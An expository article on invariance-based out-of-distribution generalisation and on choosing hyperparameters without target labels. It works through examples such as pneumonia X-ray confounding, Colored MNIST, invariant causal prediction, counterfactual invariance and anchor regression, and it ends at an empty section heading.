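# Invariance-based out-of-distribution generalisation and the problem of choosing a model without target labels

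## The problem: a model for a domain without labels

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the part of machine learning concerned with making predictions on data unlike the training data. For example, a hospital may want to use a diagnostic classifier trained on other hospitals' records but have no labelled records of its own to test it on. One family of methods is based on an assumption about what stays the same across data sources, and trains the model to rely only on that. These methods have settings that someone must choose, but there are no labelled examples from the target domain to show which choice is right.

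Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospital systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

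Much of the difference comes from the hospitals' pneumonia rates. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignored the films and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network can also tell the hospitals apart from the films. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this identified the right hospital for more than 99.9% of the films from these two systems, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana is roughly what it could do wherever knowing the hospital didn't help. The pooled score of 0.931 was therefore misleading, and the network probably didn't lose its skill in Indiana.

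To test this explanation, the same team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between them. With equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, and the confidence intervals around its two scores overlap, so the evidence that the imbalance lowered the score there is weaker than the evidence that the apparent gain did not carry over.

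Such losses are common but not universal. Zech and colleagues found a significant one in three of their five comparisons, and *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2025) cites a systematic review in which 81% of radiology studies saw performance decline on outside data. Larger models have not removed the cause. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten large networks pretrained on microscope slides and found that the outputs of all ten contained strong information about the medical centre. A simple classifier identified the centre from one network's output with 99.3% accuracy. This matters only if it affects diagnoses, so in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) progressively strengthened the correlation between diagnosis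 and hospital in the training slides while keeping the two unrelated in the test slides. Accuracy fell as the correlation grew, across the six pretrained models they tried. A standard statistical correction for centre effects worsened their combined score of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations.

### Domains, risks and features

A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The causal literature says "environment", which is why the index is usually $e$. Mount Sinai and the NIH are source domains, the ones that supply labelled training data. Indiana is the target domain, where somebody wants to use the model and has no labels to offer. (Zech and colleagues did have labels for Indiana, of course, or they could not have reported a score.)

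The risk of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute an expectation over a distribution known only through examples, so ordinary training replaces it with an average over the examples at hand. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: pool the data from all source domains and choose the predictor with the smallest average loss. ERM will use whatever lowers that average, hospital tokens included.

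A different goal is to keep the worst-domain risk small. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write it as

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all domains the predictor has to cover. The difficulty sits in that set. It contains the source domains and also domains that nobody has sampled, and Arjovsky and colleagues are willing to include hypothetical ones, up to a world in which someone has switched off the Sun. The source data therefore cannot yield the maximum. Somebody has to say how the unseen domains may differ from the seen ones, and a predictor that is best for one answer can be poor for another.

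*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the predictor into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$. The first part, $\phi$, turns the raw input into features, called the representation, and the classifier $w$ turns these features into a prediction. If the representation contains no information about the hospital, no classifier applied to it can use that information, which is why most invariance methods work on $\phi$.

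A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label holds in the source domains but can change in the target. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. A single set of photographs gives no sign that pasture is the wrong feature to learn. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and pasture differs between the two sets while the shape of a cow does not, which is a clue that pasture is the spurious feature. Pooling and shuffling the sets removes this clue because the photographs are no longer separated by country.

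### What a held-out sample can settle

Training fits a model's parameters, but the user must first set its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the number of training steps. Invariance methods add at least one more, usually a penalty weight $\lambda$ that trades average source accuracy against measured invariance. At $\lambda = 0$ such a method is plain ERM, and at a very large value it may discard useful features along with the spurious ones. The user therefore trains several candidates with different settings and needs a selection rule to choose one.

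In ordinary supervised learning, practitioners set aside a random part of the data as a validation set, train candidate models on the rest, and keep the one with the smallest average loss on the validation set. Because the candidates weren't trained on the validation examples, each one's average loss is an unbiased estimate of its risk under the distribution those examples came from, and the sampling error shrinks as the set grows. This is the risk the user cares about when the model will be used on that same distribution. When the model will be used on a different one, the validation loss still estimates the source risk, and more source examples would make that estimate more precise without making it an estimate of the target risk.

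Zech and colleagues followed standard practice. They stopped training when performance on a separate tuning set stopped improving, and reported results on test films the network had never seen. As they note, all three sets came from the same distribution, so a network that had learned to recognise the hospital passed each check. Any setting that a team tunes on its own data carries the same risk. In *MammoDiff* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in mammograms from a single institution, the researchers chose two settings on that institution's validation images, and they do not assume that the values would suit another centre.

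Holding out a whole source domain instead of a random sample comes closer to the real task, because the model is then tested on a domain it has not seen. But the shifts among the source domains need not resemble the shift to the target, as Zaveri (2026) points out in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude more generally that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it needs its own assumption about how target data relate to source data. They consider a method incomplete if it does not include a way to choose its hyperparameters.

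### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which all of this can be worked out by hand. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and asks for a label of 0 or 1. The construction has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model must predict.
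3. Take the final label, flip it with probability $p^e$, and colour the digit red if the outcome is 1 and green if it is 0.

Only $p^e$, the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, differs between domains. It is 0.2 in the first source domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the target.

A colour classifier predicts 1 for red and 0 for green. It is correct whenever step 3 did not flip, which has probability $1 - p^e$. A shape classifier that recognises every digit perfectly predicts the digit's preliminary label. It is correct whenever step 2 did not flip, which has probability 0.75 in every domain.

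| Domain | Colour disagrees with label | Colour classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Source 2 | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Source average | 15% | 85% | 75% |
| Target | 90% | 10% | 75% |

On the source data, a network that combines the two features cannot be more accurate than one that uses colour alone. Suppose that both labels are equally common and that an image's shape indicates 0 while its colour indicates 1. With the average disagreement rate of 15%, label 1 has weight 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and label 0 has weight 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, so the better guess follows the colour. The same holds in each source domain separately. Shape can change the network's confidence, but it never changes the best prediction.

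Results from actual training are close to this. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues had 87.4% accuracy on the source domains and 17.1% on the target. (The source accuracy exceeds the 85% that colour allows on new images, presumably because the network memorised some of its training examples.) A network given only grey images, which therefore could not use colour, had 73.0% accuracy on the target. Their invariance-trained network had 70.8% on the sources and 66.9% on the target.

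On a validation set from the source domains, the colour classifier would score ten points higher than the shape classifier, but on the target it scores 65 points lower. Its worst-domain risk over the three domains is 0.9, compared with 0.25 for the shape classifier.

In this example, the colour classifier beats the shape classifier in any domain where colour disagrees with the label less than 25% of the time. In a target domain with a disagreement rate of 15%, the shape classifier would be ten points less accurate. The case for shape therefore depends on the belief that the disagreement rate can change a lot between domains. The two source domains, at 20% and 10%, show that the rate varies, but not that it can vary by a large amount.

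### How much of the target is visible

A user's options for dealing with this depend on what data the target domain provides. When it provides none, the problem is called domain generalisation. The user then has only labelled data from the source domains and an assumption about what carries over to the target. In Colored MNIST, these are the only possible grounds for rejecting the colour classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that such assumptions cannot be tested beforehand, including the usual assumption that training and test data share a distribution.

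Often the target does supply inputs, but not labels. A new hospital, for example, has plenty of X-rays that no radiologist has yet labelled. This setting is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Unlabelled inputs can reveal that something has changed. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the digit's preliminary label when steps 2 and 3 both flip or neither does. That happens for 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the images in the first source domain and 70% in the second, but for only 30% in the target. A user who can read digits would see this drop without any labels.

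The user would not see what caused it. In an alternative target, colour could still disagree with the label 10% of the time, as in the second source domain, while the relation between digit and label is reversed, so that step 2 flips 75% of the labels. Colour and preliminary label would then match in 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the images. If the two digit groups are equally common, the unlabelled images have the same distribution in both targets, but in the alternative target the colour classifier is right 90% of the time and the shape classifier 25%. The user therefore needs an assumption about which relation is stable to distinguish the two targets.

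A few target labels are enough to choose between the colour and shape classifiers. Among ten labelled target images, the colour classifier would get about one right and the shape classifier seven or eight. When most of the target data remain unlabelled, this setting is usually called semi-supervised domain adaptation, though the terminology is less consistent here and the broader term transfer learning also covers it. Target labels can also change the goal. The reversed colour classifier, which answers 0 for red, is more accurate than the shape classifier on the target, at 90%, but gets only 20% and 10% on the source domains. It may therefore suit someone who needs predictions only for this target, but not someone who is also concerned about the next domain.

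Readers cannot always tell which of these situations a published result belongs to. Benchmark builders hold labels for every domain because they need them for grading. A researcher who tunes on the target's labels is no longer doing domain generalisation, even if the paper's title uses the term. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. They also complain that some papers never describe how hyperparameters were chosen, so readers cannot rule out oracle selection.

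The user first states the invariance. In Colored MNIST, the relation between shape and label stays fixed, while the relation between colour and label may change. The user then checks that the source domains can reveal this invariance, which they could not if colour disagreed with the label 20% of the time in both. Finally, the user trains candidates at several penalty weights, selects one using whatever target data there are, and reports the choice with the data and assumption behind it.

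## Stating what must stay the same across domains

To state an invariance, the user has to name a quantity that is equal in every domain. Researchers have used several. Let $\phi(X^e)$ stand for the features that a representation computes from the inputs of domain $e$, and let $e'$ be any other domain. The main candidates are:

- Feature matching: the features have the same distribution, $P(\phi(X^e)) = P(\phi(X^{e'}))$.
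- Class-conditional matching: among examples with the same label, the features have the same distribution, $P(\phi(X^e) \mid Y^e) = P(\phi(X^{e'}) \mid Y^{e'})$.
- Label invariance: among examples with the same features, the labels have the same distribution, $P(Y^e \mid \phi(X^e)) = P(Y^{e'} \mid \phi(X^{e'}))$.
- Mean invariance: examples with the same features have the same average label, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \phi(X^{e'}) = h]$, for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both domains.
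- A shared optimal classifier: a single classifier $w$ has the lowest possible risk on top of $\phi$ in every domain, $w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \phi)$ for all $e$.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a predictor invariant if its classifier, applied to the features $h$, is optimal in every domain. They point out that for squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities), this is equivalent to mean invariance. Under both losses, the best prediction for inputs with features $h$ is their average label, so one classifier can be optimal in two domains only if the averages agree. Label invariance is stricter, because two domains can have the same average label but different scatter around it. The two conditions are equivalent when the label is 0 or 1, since the average is then the probability of a 1.

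The choice of loss can determine whether a feature has the same optimal classifier in every source domain. In Colored MNIST, colour has a shared optimal classifier if the risk is the error rate, because predicting 1 for red and 0 for green is the best rule based on colour alone in both source domains. Under cross-entropy, colour has no shared optimal classifier, because the best predicted probability of label 1 for a red image is 80% in the first domain and 90% in the second.

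Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, treat mean invariance as the minimal requirement behind all invariant learning methods. This is true of methods that constrain the label given the features, but a representation can satisfy feature matching without mean invariance, as the colour example below shows. Tang and Liu also note that a representation that outputs 0 for every input is perfectly invariant by their measure but of little use for prediction. The goal is therefore to find the most accurate predictor among those that satisfy the chosen condition.

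### Where the definitions conflict

Suppose both labels in Colored MNIST are equally common. Half of the images are then red in every domain, however often colour disagrees with the label, so colour satisfies feature matching, as does shape. A user who asked for feature matching and then kept the more accurate of the two features would keep colour. Colour fails both class-conditional matching and mean invariance, because 80% of the images with label 1 are red in the first source domain and 90% in the second. Shape satisfies all the conditions.

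Bayes' rule shows how the conditions are related:

$$P(Y \mid \phi(X)) = \frac{P(\phi(X) \mid Y)\, P(Y)}{P(\phi(X))}$$

If class-conditional matching holds and the class frequencies $P(Y)$ are equal across domains, every term on the right-hand side is the same in each domain, so feature matching and label invariance both follow. This argument does not apply when the class frequencies differ.

The pneumonia rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Suppose that, at both hospitals, 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of other patients have a certain sign on their films. The sign satisfies class-conditional matching. It fails feature matching because it appears on 41% of films at Mount Sinai and 21% at the NIH. It also fails mean invariance because 68% of patients with the sign at Mount Sinai have pneumonia, compared with 5% at the NIH. Even a perfect sign, present in every pneumonia patient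 and nobody else, would fail feature matching, because it would appear on 34% of films at Mount Sinai and 1% at the NIH.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a starker case against feature matching. Half of the source examples and 90% of the target examples have label 1, and the domains are otherwise the same. Feature matching forces the classifier to predict 1 equally often in both domains. If it is perfect on the source, it predicts 1 for half of the target examples, so its target accuracy is at most 60%. (The paper gives this maximum as 20%, which appears to be a mistake.) A classifier trained on the source without any invariance condition would have remained accurate.

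Class-conditional matching also fails when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 80% of the digits in a new version of Colored MNIST are 5 to 9, instead of half. As before, 75% of these digits have label 1, so the relation between shape and label is unchanged. But the share of label-1 images that show one of these digits rises from 75% to 92%, so shape no longer satisfies class-conditional matching. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that in a classification problem with noisy labels where only the input distribution differs between domains, class-conditional matching almost always excludes every informative representation. This includes the unprocessed input, even though it predicts equally well in every domain.

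Which condition to impose depends on how the inputs and labels are generated, and the user cannot determine it from the data alone. The causal literature has a notation for describing this process.

### Structural equation models and interventions

A structural equation model describes how each variable gets its value. It has one equation per variable:

$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i), N_i)$$

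The arrow means assignment. $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$, the parents of $X_i$, are its direct causes, and $N_i$ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape and some noise determine the label, and the label and more noise determine the colour, so shape is a cause of the label and colour is an effect.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new domain. In Colored MNIST, the two source domains and the target domain differ by an intervention on the equation for colour.

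If no intervention changes the label's equation, $Y \leftarrow f_Y(\mathrm{Pa}(Y), N_Y)$, then the function $f_Y$ and the distribution of the noise $N_Y$ are the same in every domain. Because the noise is independent of the parents, the distribution of $Y$ given its parents is also the same, however much the distribution of the parents changes. Economists have discussed this property since the 1940s under the name autonomy.

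The argument requires all of the label's direct causes, and neither indirect causes nor effects can replace them. Rain causes accidents by making roads wet, so on a road with a roof over it, rain no longer predicts accidents but wetness still does. The number of tow trucks on a road is an effect of accidents, and it predicts them only until the city changes how it sends the trucks out. The argument also requires that no hidden variable influences both the label and its direct causes, because such a variable would make the noise depend on those causes.

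If interventions could change the label's equation arbitrarily, past data would give no information about the next domain. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. One such assumption is that interventions leave the label's equation unchanged.

### Invariant causal prediction

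Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, run this argument backwards. If the direct causes predict the label in the same way in every domain, then a search for sets of variables that do so should find the causes. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the input variables, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that a regression of the label on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the prediction errors) in every domain.
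2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject the hypothesis at a chosen level $\alpha$, for example 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to all the subsets kept.

The faster of the two tests fits one regression to the pooled data, then compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each domain with those in the others. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the knockout experiments than in the observational data, so the test rejected the empty subset. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the test did not reject the subset containing only that gene. The procedure then reports YPL273W if the test rejects every subset without it, and nothing otherwise.

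The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $S^*$ be the true set of direct causes and $\hat{S}$ the set that the procedure reports. A valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever it does not, $S^*$ is among the subsets kept, and a variable outside $S^*$ cannot belong to all of them. So

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This limits false discoveries, but the method can still miss true causes. If the subsets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_3\}$ both survive, the procedure reports nothing because they share no variable. It also reports nothing with a single domain, because there is no second domain in which the empty subset could fail. With unlimited data, adding domains never shrinks the set of causes the method can identify and may enlarge it, but this does not determine how many domains a user needs or what kind. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method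 tended to reject true causes along with everything else.

An empty report doesn't help someone who wants predictions. Other researchers instead use the most accurate of the invariant models, as Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues note in *Anchor regression* (2018). The search soon requires a lot of computation, since 20 variables already have about a million subsets.

Images pose a deeper problem because a subset of the inputs is a subset of pixels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the case where every observed variable mixes causes and effects. No subset then isolates the causes, even if the label's equation stays the same across domains. A method has to construct the features first, so the definitions above refer to a representation $\phi$ rather than a list of variables.

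### A worked example with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a model of three variables, the first example in their paper:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2$$

The three noise terms are independent and normal with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, which in turn causes $X_2$. In one source domain $\sigma^2$ is 10, and in the other it is 20. The task is to predict $Y$ with a weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

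$X_1$ and $X_2$ are both noisy readings of $Y$, with error variances $\sigma^2$ and 1 respectively. The best combination weights each reading in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, which gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The combination's expected squared error is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$.

| | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
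| Cause alone: weights on $(X_1, X_2)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cause alone: squared error | 10 | 20 |
| Both variables: weights on $(X_1, X_2)$ | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| Both variables: squared error | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weights in both domains. In a regression on $X_2$ alone, the weight is 0.95 in the first domain and 0.98 in the second. But the regression on the cause has an average error of 15, while ERM on the pooled data, with equal amounts from each domain, has an average error of 0.94, with weights of about (0.06, 0.94). The ranking would be the same on any held-out sample from the source domains. Minimising the larger of the two source errors would not help either, because it gives the best predictor for the second domain, which has a weight of 0.95 on the effect.

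The ranking changes when someone intervenes on $X_2$. If an intervention fixes $X_2$ at 0 in a domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the squared error of the pooled predictor rises to about 19, while the error of the predictor that uses only the cause remains 10. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider an intervention that sets $X_2$ to a million. The pooled predictor then predicts a value near 940,000 in every case, and its squared error is close to 900 billion. Their set of domains includes arbitrarily large interventions on $X_2$, so any predictor that gives $X_2$ a nonzero weight has an infinite worst-domain risk.

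In the same example, the cause $X_1$ satisfies mean invariance but not feature matching, class-conditional matching or label invariance. Feature matching fails because the variance of $X_1$ doubles from one source domain to the other. Class-conditional matching fails because the spread of $X_1$ among examples with the same label grows too. Label invariance fails because the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Mean invariance holds because the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both domains.

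Invariant causal prediction requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every domain, so with enough data it would reject every subset here, including the true cause. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow more interventions than Peters and colleagues. They let the label's noise vary within a finite range, as long as the average label given its direct causes stays the same. Lu and colleagues relax the requirement in the same way in their more general model, reasoning that noise with a mean of zero does not change the average.

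Lu and colleagues also give each of the three variables its own noise level. In their formulas, the weights of the two-variable regression depend only on the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$. If the source domains differed only in the noise of $X_1$, these weights would be the same in every domain, and the effect, $X_2$, would look as stable as the cause, $X_1$.

### When the label causes the input

In many problems the input contains no cause of the label. An X-ray image, for example, is an effect of the tumour it shows. The causal literature calls predicting a label from its effects anticausal prediction. The direct causes of a tumour, such as age or exposure to radiation, are mostly absent from the image, so the advice to predict from causes alone would leave the user with almost nothing to predict from.

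A different part of the model is stable here. If the equation that turns a disease into an image stays the same, the relevant features have the same distribution among the sick, and among the healthy, in every hospital. That is class-conditional matching. The probability of disease given the image does change, because it depends on how common the disease is, but Bayes' rule gives the correction:

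$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid h)}{P(Y=0 \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid Y=1)}{P(h \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

For the imaginary pneumonia sign above, the first factor on the right is 0.8/0.2 = 4 at every hospital. Only the second factor has to be estimated from the target hospital, and unlabelled films are enough for that if the assumption holds. If the sign appears on 26% of a third hospital's films, the pneumonia rate there is 10%, since 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

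The direction of causation between input and label is not always obvious. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students who disagree about it. One has heard the argument that handwritten digits are effects of what the writer had in mind, which makes digit recognition anticausal. The other replies that a person usually produces the label by looking at the image, so the input causes the label. On the second view, the causation in a hospital's data depends on where the labels come from. If they are a radiologist's readings of the film, the film causes them, but if they are biopsy results, the tumour causes both the result and the look of the film.

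Data from two domains are sometimes enough to identify the causal direction. Arjovsky writes that in a problem with only two variables, one can find it by checking whether $P(Y \mid X)$ or $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same across domains. The check fails if both stay the same.

### Counterfactual invariance

Sometimes the user can name the attribute that should not matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common test of language models: replace "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" in a product review and see whether a prediction of the review's helpfulness changes. Let $Z$ be the attribute, here the sentiment, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been with sentiment $z$ and everything else equal. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

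$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

This condition applies to single examples and does not mention domains. A user can try to satisfy it with data from one domain if the data include $Z$ or a stand-in for it, such as a star rating for sentiment.

Nobody observes the same review written with two sentiments, so ordinary data cannot confirm the condition. Veitch and colleagues derive consequences that data can contradict, and these depend on the causal direction:

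- If the label causes the input, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. An example is a film's star rating, which shapes the text of the review, with the film's genre as $Z$.
- If the input causes the label, and $Z$ and the label are associated through a common cause, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ overall. Helpfulness votes are an example, because readers vote on the basis of the text. The common cause could be the product type, if books attract both warmer reviews and more generous voters.
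- If the input causes the label but the association comes from how someone selected the data, the independence must again hold among examples with the same label. This case carries a further assumption, that the association is purely spurious: given $Z$, the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence contains everything the text can say about the label.

In general, a useful predictor cannot satisfy both kinds of independence. In the training data that Veitch and colleagues built from Amazon reviews, the label was 1 for 30% of the examples with $Z = 1$ and 70% of those with $Z = 0$. A predictor that is right 80% of the time for each label, whatever the value of $Z$, is independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. But it predicts 1 for 38% of the examples with $Z = 1$ and 62% of those with $Z = 0$. To equalise these overall rates, it would have to treat examples with the same label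 differently depending on $Z$.

Their experiments show the effect of choosing the wrong independence. They fine-tuned the language model BERT with a penalty for violating one or the other independence. In one experiment, the label was the review score, which causes the text, and they planted a meaningless signal by altering the words "the" and "a". They then switched the signal and counted how often the predicted label changed. The matching penalty reduced this to 1.4% of reviews. The mismatched penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and making that penalty strong enough to stabilise the predicted probabilities greatly reduced accuracy.

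On real reviews, where the label was whether the product carried the tag "Clothing", they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap than it was without any penalty. A third dataset contains pairs of sentences, with text that annotators wrote to fit a given label, such as "contradiction". Negation words are more common in the contradictions. The matching penalty clearly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, and the mismatched penalty did not. When the matching penalty was too strong, the model returned the same answer for every input.

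These results come from one model, a few datasets and shifts that the researchers mostly created themselves, but their direction agrees with the theory. For domain shift, the theory assumes that the source and target have the same causal structure and class frequencies, and differ only in the common cause or the selection. If the label causes the input, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest source risk then also has the lowest target risk among all counterfactually invariant predictors. If the input causes the label, the result also requires that the association is purely spurious and that any common cause has an additive effect on the label.

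The comparison is only with other counterfactually invariant predictors. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Detail is then useful for prediction in every domain, but a counterfactually invariant predictor cannot use it, because sentiment influences how detailed a review is. So the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-domain risk. It does when, in addition to the conditions above, the association is purely spurious and each value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label.

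The independence from $Z$ among examples with the same label resembles class-conditional matching, with $Z$ in place of the domain. Veitch and colleagues show that the two can coincide when the label causes the input and domains differ in an unseen common cause, but they warn against treating $Z$ as a domain label. For example, reviews from two websites may differ in quality, and we wouldn't expect a review to have been identical if it had been written for the other site.

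### When the shifts have a limit

The worked example makes causal predictors look safer than they would be in ordinary use, because setting $X_2$ to a million is an extreme intervention. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the noise variance in the equation for $X_2$ would have to rise from 1 to about 11 before the cause alone beat the pooled predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the general objection that shifts are seldom arbitrarily large in practice, and that guarding against such shifts makes a predictor inaccurate on the source data and on moderately shifted data.

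Their alternative, anchor regression, lets the user choose how much protection to buy. It needs an anchor $A$, a variable from outside the system that makes the data heterogeneous, such as an indicator of the domain. The method splits each residual into the part that a linear function of $A$ can predict, written $P_A$, and the rest, and it gives the predictable part its own weight $\gamma$:

$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^{\top} b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y - X^{\top} b)\right)^2\right]$$

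With a domain indicator as the anchor, the predictable part is the average residual in each domain. At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At $\gamma = 0$, it ignores differences between the domains' averages. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. Under the assumptions of instrumental variables regression, the limit is the causal predictor.

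A variant of the worked example shows where the protection comes from. Keep $\sigma^2 = 10$ in both source domains, and let the equation for $X_2$ add 1 in one of them and subtract 1 in the other. A predictor with weight $a$ on $X_2$ and $1 - a$ on $X_1$ then has an average residual of size $a$ in each domain, and anchor regression minimises

$$10(1-a)^2 + a^2 + \gamma a^2$$

In a target domain where the equation for $X_2$ adds or subtracts $c$ instead of 1, the expected squared error is $10(1-a)^2 + a^2 + c^2 a^2$. The two expressions are equal when $\gamma = c^2$, and both are then minimised at $a = 10/(11 + \gamma)$. A user who picks $\gamma = 9$ therefore minimises the expected squared error in a target with a shift of 3, which is the worst case among all shifts up to 3.

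| Shift $c$ in the target | Least squares ($\gamma = 1$, $a = 0.83$) | Anchor regression ($\gamma = 9$, $a = 0.5$) | Cause alone ($a = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the sources | 1.7 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 70.4 | 27.8 | 10 |

Each predictor in the table is the best of the three for one of the shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, the solutions minimise the worst-case risk over certain shifts up to a strength set by $\gamma$. This guarantee holds even if the anchor influences the label directly, which instrumental variables regression does not permit, but the solutions then lose their causal interpretation.

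Anchor regression protects only against the kind of shift that the anchor produces in the source data. In the original example, the domains differ in variance but not in mean. With a domain indicator as the anchor, every predictor has an average residual of zero in both domains, so anchor regression returns the least-squares solution for any $\gamma$. Choosing $\gamma$ also requires guessing how large the shift in the target will be. In the variant above, the source domains show shifts of size 1, but we can't tell from them whether the next domain will have a shift of 1, 3 or 10.

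### From the kind of shift to the definition

A user can choose a condition by asking what will differ in the target and which way the causation runs.

| What differs between domains | Causal direction | Condition to state |
|---|---|---|
| Recording conditions, such as the scanner, with equal class frequencies | Label causes input | Class-conditional matching, which here implies feature matching |
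| Class frequencies | Label causes input | Class-conditional matching, then a correction for the new frequencies |
| The mix of inputs | Input causes label | Label invariance |
| The mix of inputs and the noise in the label | Input causes label | Mean invariance, or equivalently a shared optimal classifier under squared error or cross-entropy |
| The link between a recorded attribute $Z$ and the label | Label causes input | Prediction independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label |
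| The same link, through a common cause | Input causes label | Prediction independent of $Z$ overall |
| Shifts of limited size, of a kind seen in the sources | Either, in a linear model | Anchor regression, with $\gamma$ set to the expected size |

Feature matching has no row in the table because it is reliable only when class frequencies are equal across domains, and even then a colour feature can match. It is still attractive because users can check it in the target domain without labels.

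Several rows may apply at once. A new hospital may have both a different scanner and a different pneumonia rate, and class-conditional matching covers that combination. If its patients also arrive at a later stage of the disease, the films of those with pneumonia will look different too. Class-conditional matching then fails along with feature matching, and there is no particular reason to expect mean invariance to hold. The conditions are then at best approximately true, and the user has to measure how far each one is from holding.

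## Measuring how far an invariance carries over

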